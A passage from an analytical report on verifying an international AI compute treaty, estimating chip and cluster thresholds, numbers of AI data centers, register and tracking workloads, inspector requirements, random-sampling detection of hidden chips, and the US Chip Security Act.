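The last reason is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They acknowledge that their own limit of 16 will be challenging to enforce, and say they avoided a lower number partly because it would be even harder.

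The training limits, by contrast, are a reason for a lower cluster threshold. If algorithms improve, small clusters become more dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. If the memory limit also halved, five H200s would exceed it, so every standard H200 server would count as a covered cluster.

### Limits in other proposals

Other proposals set their limits much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Three limit processing speed: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and MIRI's draft. The first two would require a license for clusters above one speed and ban clusters above a higher one.

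The table converts each limit to H100s at 16-bit precision. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at the limit, running at full speed, would take to reach the same proposal's matching limit on a training run.

| Limit (operations per second) | H100s | Proposal and effect | Matching training limit | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | Scher and colleagues: monitoring | 10²² | 7.3 days |
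| 10¹⁷ | 101 | Miotti and colleagues: license | 10²⁵ | 3.2 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,011 | Aguirre: license | 10²⁵ | 116 days |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,111 | Miotti and colleagues: ban | 10²⁷ | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁰ | 101,112 | Aguirre: ban | 10²⁷ | 116 days |

The proposals with higher speed limits also have higher training limits. Miotti and colleagues allow six times MIRI's speed before regulation begins, but also training runs 1,000 times as large. Their speed limit is the most cautious of the three relative to the training limit. A cluster just under Aguirre's licensing limit could reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months at full speed, or eight months at half speed, so his proposal relies more heavily on other checks.

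The number of chips needed to reach a threshold also depends on the number format. A limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second is about 100 H100s at 16 bits but about 50 at 8 bits. A treaty that gave only the speed would leave room for its parties to disagree by a factor of two about how many chips reach the limit.

### What public lists of sites cover

The best public list of large sites is Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which in September 2026 covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the total was about 40 million H100-equivalents, those sites averaged roughly 200,000 each. Coverage has grown quickly from an early version that tracked 13 large American sites with about 15% of a much smaller stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A July 2026 copy listed 99 data centers, probably because it grouped or selected facilities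 differently from the September version.

In the July copy, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 15 times the threshold of Aguirre's proposed ban. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1,019,000, and three other large sites, owned by Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had about 800,000 each. Together, these five sites held 4.9 million, or about 15% of the total buyers had received by mid-year.

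Lists of individual clusters cover only a small share of the chips sold. Air Street Press's index counts 460,904 Hopper chips in named clusters running by July 2026, about 11% of the 4.3 million that Nvidia sold. It counts 41,208 A100s, less than 5% of sales. The counts are exact for many national supercomputers, whose operators publish them, but those for private clusters are estimates. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset of more than 500 large clusters.

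The usual source for smaller sites is a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-equivalents and 0.1 megawatts can power 100. This is a fair approximation for recent hardware, since Epoch AI's figures for Abilene work out to 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

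These estimates include data centers of every kind, not only AI sites. A bank's data center can draw 10 megawatts without containing any accelerators. The estimates also leave out clusters in laboratories and offices that are not labeled as data centers, and Pilz and Heim warned that they had probably missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. There appears to be no newer public estimate that divides AI sites by size.

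### Estimating the number of AI sites

A rough estimate is possible from the total capacity, the size of the largest site and an assumption about how quickly sites become more common as they get smaller. The calculation below assumes that the number of sites grows by a constant factor, *f*, each time the minimum size falls tenfold. Cities and companies roughly follow this kind of pattern, but nobody has shown that AI clusters do. The number of sites with more than *x* H100-equivalents is then:

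N(x) = C × (x⁻ᵃ − M⁻ᵃ), where a = log₁₀ f

M is the size of the largest site, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. C is the value that makes the total capacity of all sites above 16 H100-equivalents equal 40 million.

Epoch AI's list helps narrow down *f*. Its 86 sites hold 44% of capacity, so the 86 largest sites in the world must hold at least that much. They would hold 70% if *f* were 4, 54% if it were 6 and 42% if it were 8, so 8 is probably too high. The table uses 4 and 6, with site counts widened by 20% in each direction because the world total could be off by that much.

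| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Corresponding limit | AI sites, September 2026 | Share of capacity | All data centers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 50–90 | 49–67% | No estimate |
| Above 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 280–480 | 73–87% | 335–1,325 |
| Above 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1,100–2,900 | 87–96% | Between the rows above and below |
| Above 100 | 10¹⁷ | 4,600–18,000 | 96–99% | 10,000–30,000 |
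| Above 16 | MIRI's limit | 14,000–73,000 | 100% by assumption | No estimate |

The upper rows are fairly reliable because large sites hold most of the world's capacity, and that total is roughly known. The bottom row depends almost entirely on the assumed pattern, because small clusters hold so little capacity that their number could double without noticeably changing the total.

The lower half of each range seems more likely for small sites. If *f* were 6, sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would hold 13% of capacity. But at the end of 2025, all owners outside China except seven large companies together held only 17%, and specialist cloud companies with sizable data centers probably owned much of that. If *f* were 4, small sites would hold a more plausible 4%, and about 18,000 sites would be above MIRI's limit. The calculation ignores the memory test, which would add some clusters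 of H20s, A100s and workstation cards. For example, if a tenth of the roughly 600,000 fastest workstation cards were in buildings with 30 each, they would add 2,000 sites.

Lowering the threshold from 100 H100-equivalents to 16 triples or quadruples the number of sites covered but adds only 1% to 4% of capacity. Most of the additional sites would belong to universities, small firms, hospitals and rendering studios with a few servers each. Mid-sized clusters are easier to identify. Air Street Press lists 4,000 Blackwell chips (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) each at SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea, and 1,024 (about 2,500 H100-equivalents) at E2E Networks in India.

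Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could phase in monitoring, requiring it within 10 days for data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents and in the following 30 days for those above 10,000. On the table's estimates, the first stage would involve fewer than 100 sites with half or more of the world's capacity, and the second would add a few hundred. They point out that phasing would also give states more time to hide chips in smaller sites. Their main draft instead gives every covered cluster the same 120 days.

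The number of sites would fall after the treaty began, because MIRI's draft requires owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move their chips into shared, monitored facilities. They would retain ownership of the chips and use them remotely. On the estimates above, those clusters hold between 1.8 million and 5.1 million H100-equivalents, which would fill about 180 to 510 facilities of 10,000 each. Inspectors would then have perhaps 1,300 to 3,400 sites to visit regularly instead of tens of thousands. However, removing the chips would be a very large operation in the first months, and much of the work would involve organizations with one or two servers.

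### Who owns the capacity

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's capacity among the largest companies and a few broader groups. The table shows this division at the end of 2025. Its figures for the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center networks, come from applying the 71% share Epoch AI gives them to a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Share |
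|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |

Ownership has become more concentrated since the start of 2024, when the hyperscalers' share was 63%. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022.

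Capacity per owner drops quickly after the largest few. CoreWeave is the biggest "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to computing capacity, those 15 average less than 57,000 H100-equivalents each. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and there is no complete list of the other owners.

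Many of the other owners are outside the United States and China. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", a loose term for projects that governments promote to build up their own country's computing. It named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations of these customers. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore need inspection rights in many other countries to reach the smaller owners.

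### The share traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Both numbers are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since the table's figures for the seven companies add up to 15.7 million. The traced share is therefore 78% of capacity. Another 6% belongs to Chinese companies that Epoch AI doesn't name individually.

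The remaining 17%, or 3.36 million H100-equivalents, is probably about 2 million physical chips, if the mix of chips is similar to CoreWeave's or to Nvidia's sales outside China. Much of it belongs to known companies that Epoch AI has not modeled separately, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that untraceable chips number on the order of a million.

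Some of the 17% is smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia, so they would fall in this last group and make up between a tenth and a half of its capacity. These chips will be among the hardest to register because their owners already have reason to hide them.

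Inspectors also can't locate chips from an owner's name alone. Epoch AI's ownership data don't show which country a company's chips are in, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Public sources can link 78% of capacity to a named company, but only 44% to a known site by Epoch AI's latest count. Seven companies know where their own 15.7 million H100-equivalents are, so they could quickly supply much of the missing information.

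The owner is often not the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. A register organized by owner would list few chips under either company's name, though both train some of the most capable models in the world.

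At Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. MIRI's draft requires individuals and organizations with covered clusters to declare them, but it doesn't say which of these companies would have to declare this one. The building's operator is probably the most practical choice, since it can confirm what is inside and let inspectors in. In a shared data center, only the operator could also tell that several tenants' servers, each below the limit, together exceed it.

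## The work of registering, tracking and inspecting covered chips

Registration work grows with the number of chips, tracking work with the number of sales, moves, repairs and disposals, and inspection work with the number of sites. At a threshold of 4,800 TPP, tracking would produce roughly 45 million records a year. Covering every discrete graphics card would produce about 260 million. Regular inspection of 1,000 sites would take about 200 inspectors, and 20,000 sites would take about 4,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, says it has a core group of just over 275 inspectors worldwide.

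### Entries in the register

MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, and requires an update at least every 90 days after that. Scher and colleagues want the register to list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where these exist. Chips outside a covered cluster don't go on the register. Under the draft, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered registering all such chips but decided against it, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once the clusters are listed.

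A treaty with a per-chip threshold would have to extend these duties to every covered chip. At 4,800 TPP, owners would have to register about 30 million chips in 120 days, or 250,000 a day. If the treaty covered every graphics card, the total would rise to 270 million, or 2.25 million a day. The data would be easy to store, since at a thousand characters per entry the larger register would take up 270 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

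Collecting the entries is much harder, and how hard depends mostly on how many owners have to report. The five largest owners of AI chips already keep hardware inventories that they could export. The roughly 228 million gaming cards probably have well over a hundred million owners, most of whom have never looked for their card's serial number.

If owners had to confirm every chip in each 90-day update, or about four times a year, they would make 120 million confirmations a year at a threshold of 4,800 TPP and 1.08 billion if every card were included. A treaty could require owners to report only changes, which would remove nearly all of this work, but a chip that disappeared without being reported would stay on the register until someone looked for it. The sensible compromise is probably to require full confirmation from data centers, whose operators can automate it, and only changes from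 everyone else.

### Sales, moves, repairs and scrapping

The draft requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, within a country or across a border. The coalition must approve the transfer beforehand, and inspectors may watch it. New chips are tracked from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working chip until the coalition certifies its destruction. The destruction must be supervised, and nobody may salvage or resell the chip's parts without permission.

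The next table estimates how many records these duties would create each year if they applied to every chip at or above a threshold. It leaves out the regular confirmations. The sales figures come from the shipment estimates for the year to September 2026, and the rates for moves and repairs are guesses.

| Event | Assumption | TPP 4,800 (millions of records) | Every card (millions of records) |
|---|---|---|---|
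| First registration | One for each new chip | 13 | 59 |
| Delivery | Two transfers for each new chip | 26 | 118 |
| Later sale or move | 10% of chips a year | 3 | 27 |
| Repair | 5% of chips a year | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Scrapping | 1 million accelerators, plus cards after six years' use | 1 | 44 |
| Total | | about 45 | about 260 |

Most of the records concern new chips, so the guessed rates for moves and repairs don't affect the total very much. Doubling them would raise it by about 10% at 4,800 TPP and by about 15% with every card included.

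A notice can cover a whole shipment, which greatly reduces the number needed for data centers, where chips arrive in servers and racks. If the average notice covered 100 chips, the 29 million transfers at 4,800 TPP would need 290,000 notices a year. As a rough comparison, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, processed about 30,500 applications in fiscal 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The coalition would handle nearly ten times as many cases, with less than a quarter of the time for each. Its reviews could be much lighter, because the draft presumes approval for sales between members, but officials still could not study each case, and software would have to clear most of them.

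Notices for gaming cards would be much harder to combine. The last transfer of a new card is usually a sale to one customer, and read literally, the draft would make that customer wait two weeks for approval. With 47 million cards shipped a year, the coalition would receive about 130,000 of these notices a day. Drafters would surely exempt retail sales from the waiting period and let shops record them at the till. That wouldn't help with second-hand sales between individuals, which leave no reliable record.

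Scrapping chips requires officials to supervise the destruction as well as records. If one official can supervise the destruction of 1,000 chips a day and does so 120 days a year, destroying a million accelerators in a year would take about eight officials, and destroying 44 million chips of all kinds would take about 367. The larger figure excludes the work of collecting old cards from homes, which might well cost more than destroying them.

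### How many inspectors the sites need

The number of inspectors follows from four quantities:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

A team of two that spends three days at a site uses six person-days. Four such visits a year come to 24 person-days per site. If each inspector can spend 120 days a year in the field, the results are:

1,000 × 24 ÷ 120 = 200

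20,000 × 24 ÷ 120 = 4,000

The table applies the same assumptions to the estimated number of AI sites above each size in September 2026.

| Sites covered (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 280–480 | 56–96 |
| Above 1,000 | 1,100–2,900 | 220–580 |
| Above 100 | 4,600–18,000 | 920–3,600 |
| Above 16 (MIRI's limit) | 14,000–73,000 | 2,800–14,600 |
| MIRI's limit, after small clusters move into shared facilities | 1,300–3,400 | 260–680 |

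Moving the small clusters reduces the number of inspectors needed more than any plausible change in the length of a visit would. Two further provisions in the draft would keep the workload down. The coalition can order a state to consolidate its chips into fewer places, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

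The IAEA's record suggests that 120 field days a year per inspector is too optimistic. Its inspectors spend a little over 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 51 each. The rest of their time presumably goes to preparation, analysis, training and leave. At 51 days each, 1,000 sites would need about 470 inspectors instead of 200.

However, nuclear inspectors spend fewer than 24 person-days per site on average. In 2024 the IAEA carried out its checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of about 11 field days for each. The formula's two assumptions are wrong in opposite directions, and the errors nearly cancel out. The agency has about 210 inspectors per 1,000 locations, and the formula gives 200. The match is partly luck, and many of the nuclear locations hold little material and need only an occasional visit, but it suggests that the formula gives the right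 order of magnitude.

### Comparison with existing inspections

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). The most recent year with an exact count of field days is 2023, when the IAEA recorded 3,136 checks and 14,302 days, or 4.6 days per check. The total is in calendar days and includes ordinary inspections, checks of a facility's design, and complementary access, which means short-notice visits to places that routine inspections don't normally cover (IAEA, 2024).

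The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits far fewer civilian sites. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes regular checks at military and industrial facilities. The organization planned 200 industrial inspections in 2025, compared with 241 a year before the pandemic. Its declaration rule resembles a compute threshold, in that a plant must declare itself if it made more than 200 tonnes of certain ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. The rule covers thousands of plants, so most go uninspected in a given year.

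The American program checks whether foreign buyers are using controlled exports as they promised. In fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries. It carried out 54 before granting a license and 1,786 after shipment. Officers posted to embassies and consulates did about 88% of the total. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, so only some concerned chips.

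| Inspections | Visits or checks a year |
|---|---|
| OPCW, industry (planned, 2025) | 200 |
| US end-use checks (fiscal 2025) | 1,840 |
| IAEA (2025) | nearly 3,000 |
| Compute treaty, 1,000 sites visited four times | 4,000 |
| Compute treaty, 20,000 sites visited four times | 80,000 |

A regime for 1,000 sites would be a little larger than the nuclear one by this measure, which is ambitious but has a precedent. No arms control regime operates on the scale of 80,000 visits. Inspectors under a treaty covering 20,000 sites would have to visit only some of them each year, as the chemical inspectors do.

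These comparisons assume periodic visits, but the draft requires continuous on-site verification. If it relied on people alone, each site would need an inspector for three shifts a day, or 1,095 shifts a year. A resident inspector, who doesn't travel, might work 220 of these, so each site would need five inspectors and 1,000 sites would need 5,000. If the United States and China each insisted on their own staff, the number would double. Scher and colleagues therefore list other methods that could supplement inspectors: tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, controls built into the chips, and reruns of declared jobs to check that the operator described them truthfully. If none of these gives enough assurance, the chips must stay switched off.

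### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can discover that a large number of registered chips are missing without checking every one. They can choose entries from the register at random, go to the stated locations and see whether the chips are there.

Suppose the register lists *N* chips, *d* of them are missing, and inspectors check *n*. Each missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of them is therefore about:

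(1 − n/N)ᵈ

The treaty has to set the largest acceptable chance of missing them all, called *β*. Setting the expression equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

When *d* is large, β^(1/d) is very close to 1 − ln(1/β)/d, so the rule simplifies to:

n ≈ (N/d) ln(1/β)

A treaty cares more about computing capacity than about the number of chips. Let *C* be the total registered capacity and *Q* the goal quantity, both in H100-equivalents. If all the chips are the same, then N/d equals C/Q, and:

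n ≈ (C/Q) ln(1/β)

The formula no longer includes the number of chips. If a register lists 10 million H100s, the goal quantity is 10,000 H100-equivalents and *β* is 0.05, which means a 95% chance of detection, then C/Q is 1,000 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0, so inspectors need about 3,000 checks. A register of 100 million gaming cards, each worth 0.1 H100-equivalent, would be ten times as long, but the total capacity would be the same, so inspectors would still need about 3,000 checks.

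Checking gaming cards would take far more travel, though. If the H100s were spread across sites in the same way as the world's AI capacity, at least 2,200 of the 3,000 checks would be at fewer than 500 large data centers, where an inspector could check several chips in one visit. Almost every gaming card would require a trip to a different home or office. Inspectors would also need permission to enter, or in many countries a court order if the owner refused.

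### Registers that mix large and small chips

The simple version of the rule fails when a register contains both accelerators and gaming cards, because a cheater would hide the most powerful chips. Four thousand B200s provide 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors picking entries uniformly at random from a register of 270 million chips would need about 202,000 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that those B200s were gone.

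Inspectors can solve this by selecting chips in proportion to their capacity, so that a B200 is 25 times as likely to be picked as a card worth 0.1 H100-equivalent. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample an account by the dollar, which makes them more likely to pick large transactions. Each check then has a Q/C chance of landing on missing capacity, so the short formula applies again. It gives about 12,300 checks at 4,800 TPP, where total capacity is 41 million H100-equivalents, and about 17,700 with every card included.

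Gaming cards would account for about 450 of the 12,300 checks and about 5,400 of the 17,700. Even 5,400 is small compared with the hundreds of millions of cards, and 45 inspectors could check that many at one card a day each. By contrast, visiting every home with an RTX 4090 or 5090 once a year would take more than 8,000 inspectors.

Checks in data centers might also go quickly. Even at ten chips per person-day, checking all 12,300 would take ten inspectors a year, not counting travel. The hundreds or thousands of inspectors in the earlier estimates would mainly examine what the chips are doing, which takes much longer than confirming that they exist.

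All of this depends on inspectors choosing the chips after the owner has submitted the register, and arriving before the owner can bring in replacements from elsewhere. They must also match each chip's identity to the register, because a count of boxes would not reveal that someone had replaced a B200 with an older chip. A server can report its chips' serial numbers in seconds, but its operator controls the software that reports them. Reading the label on the chip itself means stopping the server and opening it.

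Saving on travel can also weaken the sample. Suppose the register covers 1,000 equally large sites, and inspectors choose 500 of them and check six chips at each. They still make 3,000 checks, but if all the missing chips came from one site, there is a 50% chance that no inspector visits it.

The same rule can give the number of small sites to visit. With 20,000 sites, 970 random visits a year give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of 60 sites that are cheating, but only about a 5% chance of reaching any particular site. Random visits are therefore much better at detecting a widespread practice than a single violator.

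In a 2023 paper on verifying limits on AI training, Yonadav Shavit proposed sampling chips to learn how their owners had used them. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine the snapshots on a random selection of chips. This is technically harder than checking that a chip is in its rack, but the reason for sampling is the same. A large training run leaves traces on many chips, so inspectors need to examine only some of them.

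### Choosing the goal quantity

The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters by using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The nearest equivalent for a compute treaty is the number of chips that could complete a banned training run within a useful time.

The table shows the effect of this choice for a register of 10 million H100s. The times use the same speed assumptions as MIRI's draft.

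| Goal quantity (H100s) | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 295,000 | 117 days |
| 16 | 1.7 million | 2 years |

A goal quantity of 10,000 chips suits a treaty that bans only runs above 10²⁷ operations, as Aguirre and Miotti et al. both propose, because 10,000 H100s would take about three years to reach that total. It is far too large for MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴, which that many hidden chips could exceed in little more than a day. Under MIRI's ceiling, the goal quantity would have to be a few hundred chips at most, and the number of checks would rise above 100,000 a year.

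How often inspectors sample also matters. Dividing 3,000 checks into four rounds of 750 gives them the same chance of detecting the loss by the end of the year, provided the chips stay missing, but the first round has only about a 53% chance of detecting it. If the ceiling on training is low, most of the harm could happen between two rounds.

### Errors in the register and chips that never enter it

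The formulas also assume that an honest register is accurate, so that a single missing chip is evidence of cheating, but real registers contain mistakes. If 1% of the entries were wrong for innocent reasons, such as a typing error or an unreported sale, a sample of 3,000 would turn up about 30 missing chips without any cheating. Hiding 10,000 out of 10 million H100s would add about three more, which is well within the normal variation between samples.

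Inspectors could investigate each missing chip, which might take much longer than the original check, or they could enlarge the sample enough to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. That would take roughly 110,000 checks and would work only if they knew the normal error rate precisely. A large cloud company might keep its records accurate enough to avoid this problem. A register of home computers seems very unlikely to be that accurate, given how often people sell, lend and throw away their old cards. This inaccuracy seems a stronger objection to registering gaming cards than the length of the list.

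Sampling a register also can't find chips that were never on it, such as those in an undeclared warehouse, and checking every entry wouldn't help. Inspectors need a second list to compare with the register, and the best one available is the manufacturers' sales records. If Nvidia supplied the serial number of every H100 it had shipped, the coalition could subtract the registered chips and the certified scrap, then ask what had happened to the rest. Factory tracking would make this possible for new chips. For older chips, the comparison would identify the last known buyer, who may have sold them years ago.

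Smuggling cases show how large the gap could be. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that a March 2026 indictment accuses three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, that is about 60,000 chips. If each is equivalent to one H100, the total is six times the goal quantity of 10,000. The charges are still unproven, and the servers may have included cheaper hardware.

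People who know about hidden chips may be more useful than any sample. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act and sent it to the House of Representatives. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, on the news site Mangalorean, the bill would give informants 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their information and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Its sponsor's office says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At the same $40,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 2,500 chips. MIRI's draft also includes whistleblower protections and incentives, and challenge inspections, which let a state demand a visit to a place it suspects.

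### Remote location checks and seals

A remote location check can replace some visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key it holds, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from less than 150 kilometers away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the owner can't make it seem closer without copying the key to another device.

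The method could show that millions of chips were still in the right country, and it would probably catch large-scale smuggling sooner than a yearly sample would. It couldn't show which building in a city a chip was in, or what the chip was computing. A chip that is switched off doesn't reply, and it may be broken, in storage or on its way to another country, so someone would still have to check in person. For home computers, remote checks would avoid thousands of visits, but they would require millions of people to let an international body locate their machines.

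Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for remote monitoring against a determined state. They cite a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, which estimated that controls able to resist a capable state acting covertly would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. Producing new chips with these controls might take another four years. Scher and colleagues think adding the controls to existing chips could be faster, taking one or two years if the coalition already knew where the chips were. In 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the 2024 study.

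Seals are older and simpler. An inspector fastens a seal to a door or container and can see on a later visit whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua. Sealing the 25 million accelerators above 4,800 TPP would take about 350,000 seals at one per 72-chip rack, or over 3 million at one per eight-chip server.

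Repairs would also limit the use of seals. If 5% of chips need attention each year, technicians would open a rack of 72 between three and four times a year, and an inspector would have to replace the seal each time. Seals would work better on rooms of switched-off chips or crates of retired A100s awaiting destruction, because nobody has a good reason to open those. For hardware in daily use, a camera on the server-room door is probably better.

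### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a chip-tracking law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop exported AI chips from reaching China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December 2026 it was close to passing. According to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

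News reports disagree about what the bill requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from supporters in Congress, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it accepts some existing security practices. The bill's text, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is closer to the second account. It requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", and periodic audits at the buyer's site are one option that would qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The law could therefore produce a worldwide system of location checks or a larger version of today's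 end-use checks.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or unannounced, and that a buyer with advance warning could move chips before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, because the sampling formula gives the right answer only if the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will check.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, disputed whether remote checks would work, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.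 Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection. Even if he is right, the conversation was about catching smugglers, and a treaty would need a system that still worked when a government was helping to defeat it.

The bill would also leave out many of the chips that a treaty must cover. Its requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover those in American data centers or those that Huawei makes and sells in China. The requirement is also meant to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and knowing the country is usually enough for that, but a treaty register must record which building the chip is in.

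## The capacity each threshold leaves unmonitored, weighed against the work

A threshold of 4,800 TPP would leave about 20 million H100-equivalents outside the regime, most of them in gaming cards. Covering every discrete graphics card might reduce that to about 7 million. But each inspector-day spent on the extra cards would cover about a fifth as much capacity as one spent on the chips added by lowering the threshold from 21,000 to 4,800. A gaming card in someone's home is also much less useful for a banned training run than its rating suggests.

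### Exempt and undeclared capacity

Exempt chips fall below the threshold, so their owners do not have to report them, while undeclared chips are covered but their owners have not reported them. Lowering the threshold reduces exempt capacity and can increase undeclared capacity, because more owners have to comply and some of them will not.

The table below combines the capture estimates for September 2026 with two assumptions. One is that owners fail to declare accelerators totaling 1 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the estimates of hidden chips discussed below. The other is that they also leave 30% of the covered capacity in graphics cards undeclared, which is a guess. "Cards" includes workstation cards.

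| Line | Exempt accelerators (million H100-equivalents) | Exempt cards | Undeclared accelerators | Undeclared cards | Total unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.5 | 0 | 33 |
| 4,800 | 0.9 | 17 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 2,400 | 0.2 | 13 | 1 | 1.9 | 16 |
| 1,600 | about 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Every card | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Lowering the threshold reduces unmonitored capacity at every step, even with poor compliance, but owners who break the rule hold a larger share of what remains. At 4,800, they hold 1.5 million of the 20 million. With every card covered, they hold all 7 million, and about 70 million cards are in breach. An unregistered H100 gives an inspector good reason to investigate, but the owner of an unregistered RTX 3070 has probably never heard of the rule.

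Only the 21,000 threshold exempts a large amount of accelerator capacity. The exempt chips would include up to a million that the January 2026 export rule could allow into China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026).

MIRI's cluster threshold would leave out nearly all gaming cards, because they are in homes, one or two at a time. If the size pattern used earlier to estimate the number of AI sites also holds below 16 H100-equivalents, the rule would leave out accelerators totaling another 0.3 million to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, in groups too small to count as clusters.

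Some covered clusters would also stay undeclared long after the draft's 120-day deadline. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to take about two years to register the clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. By the earlier estimates, these clusters hold 0.5 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total.

### How much is already hidden

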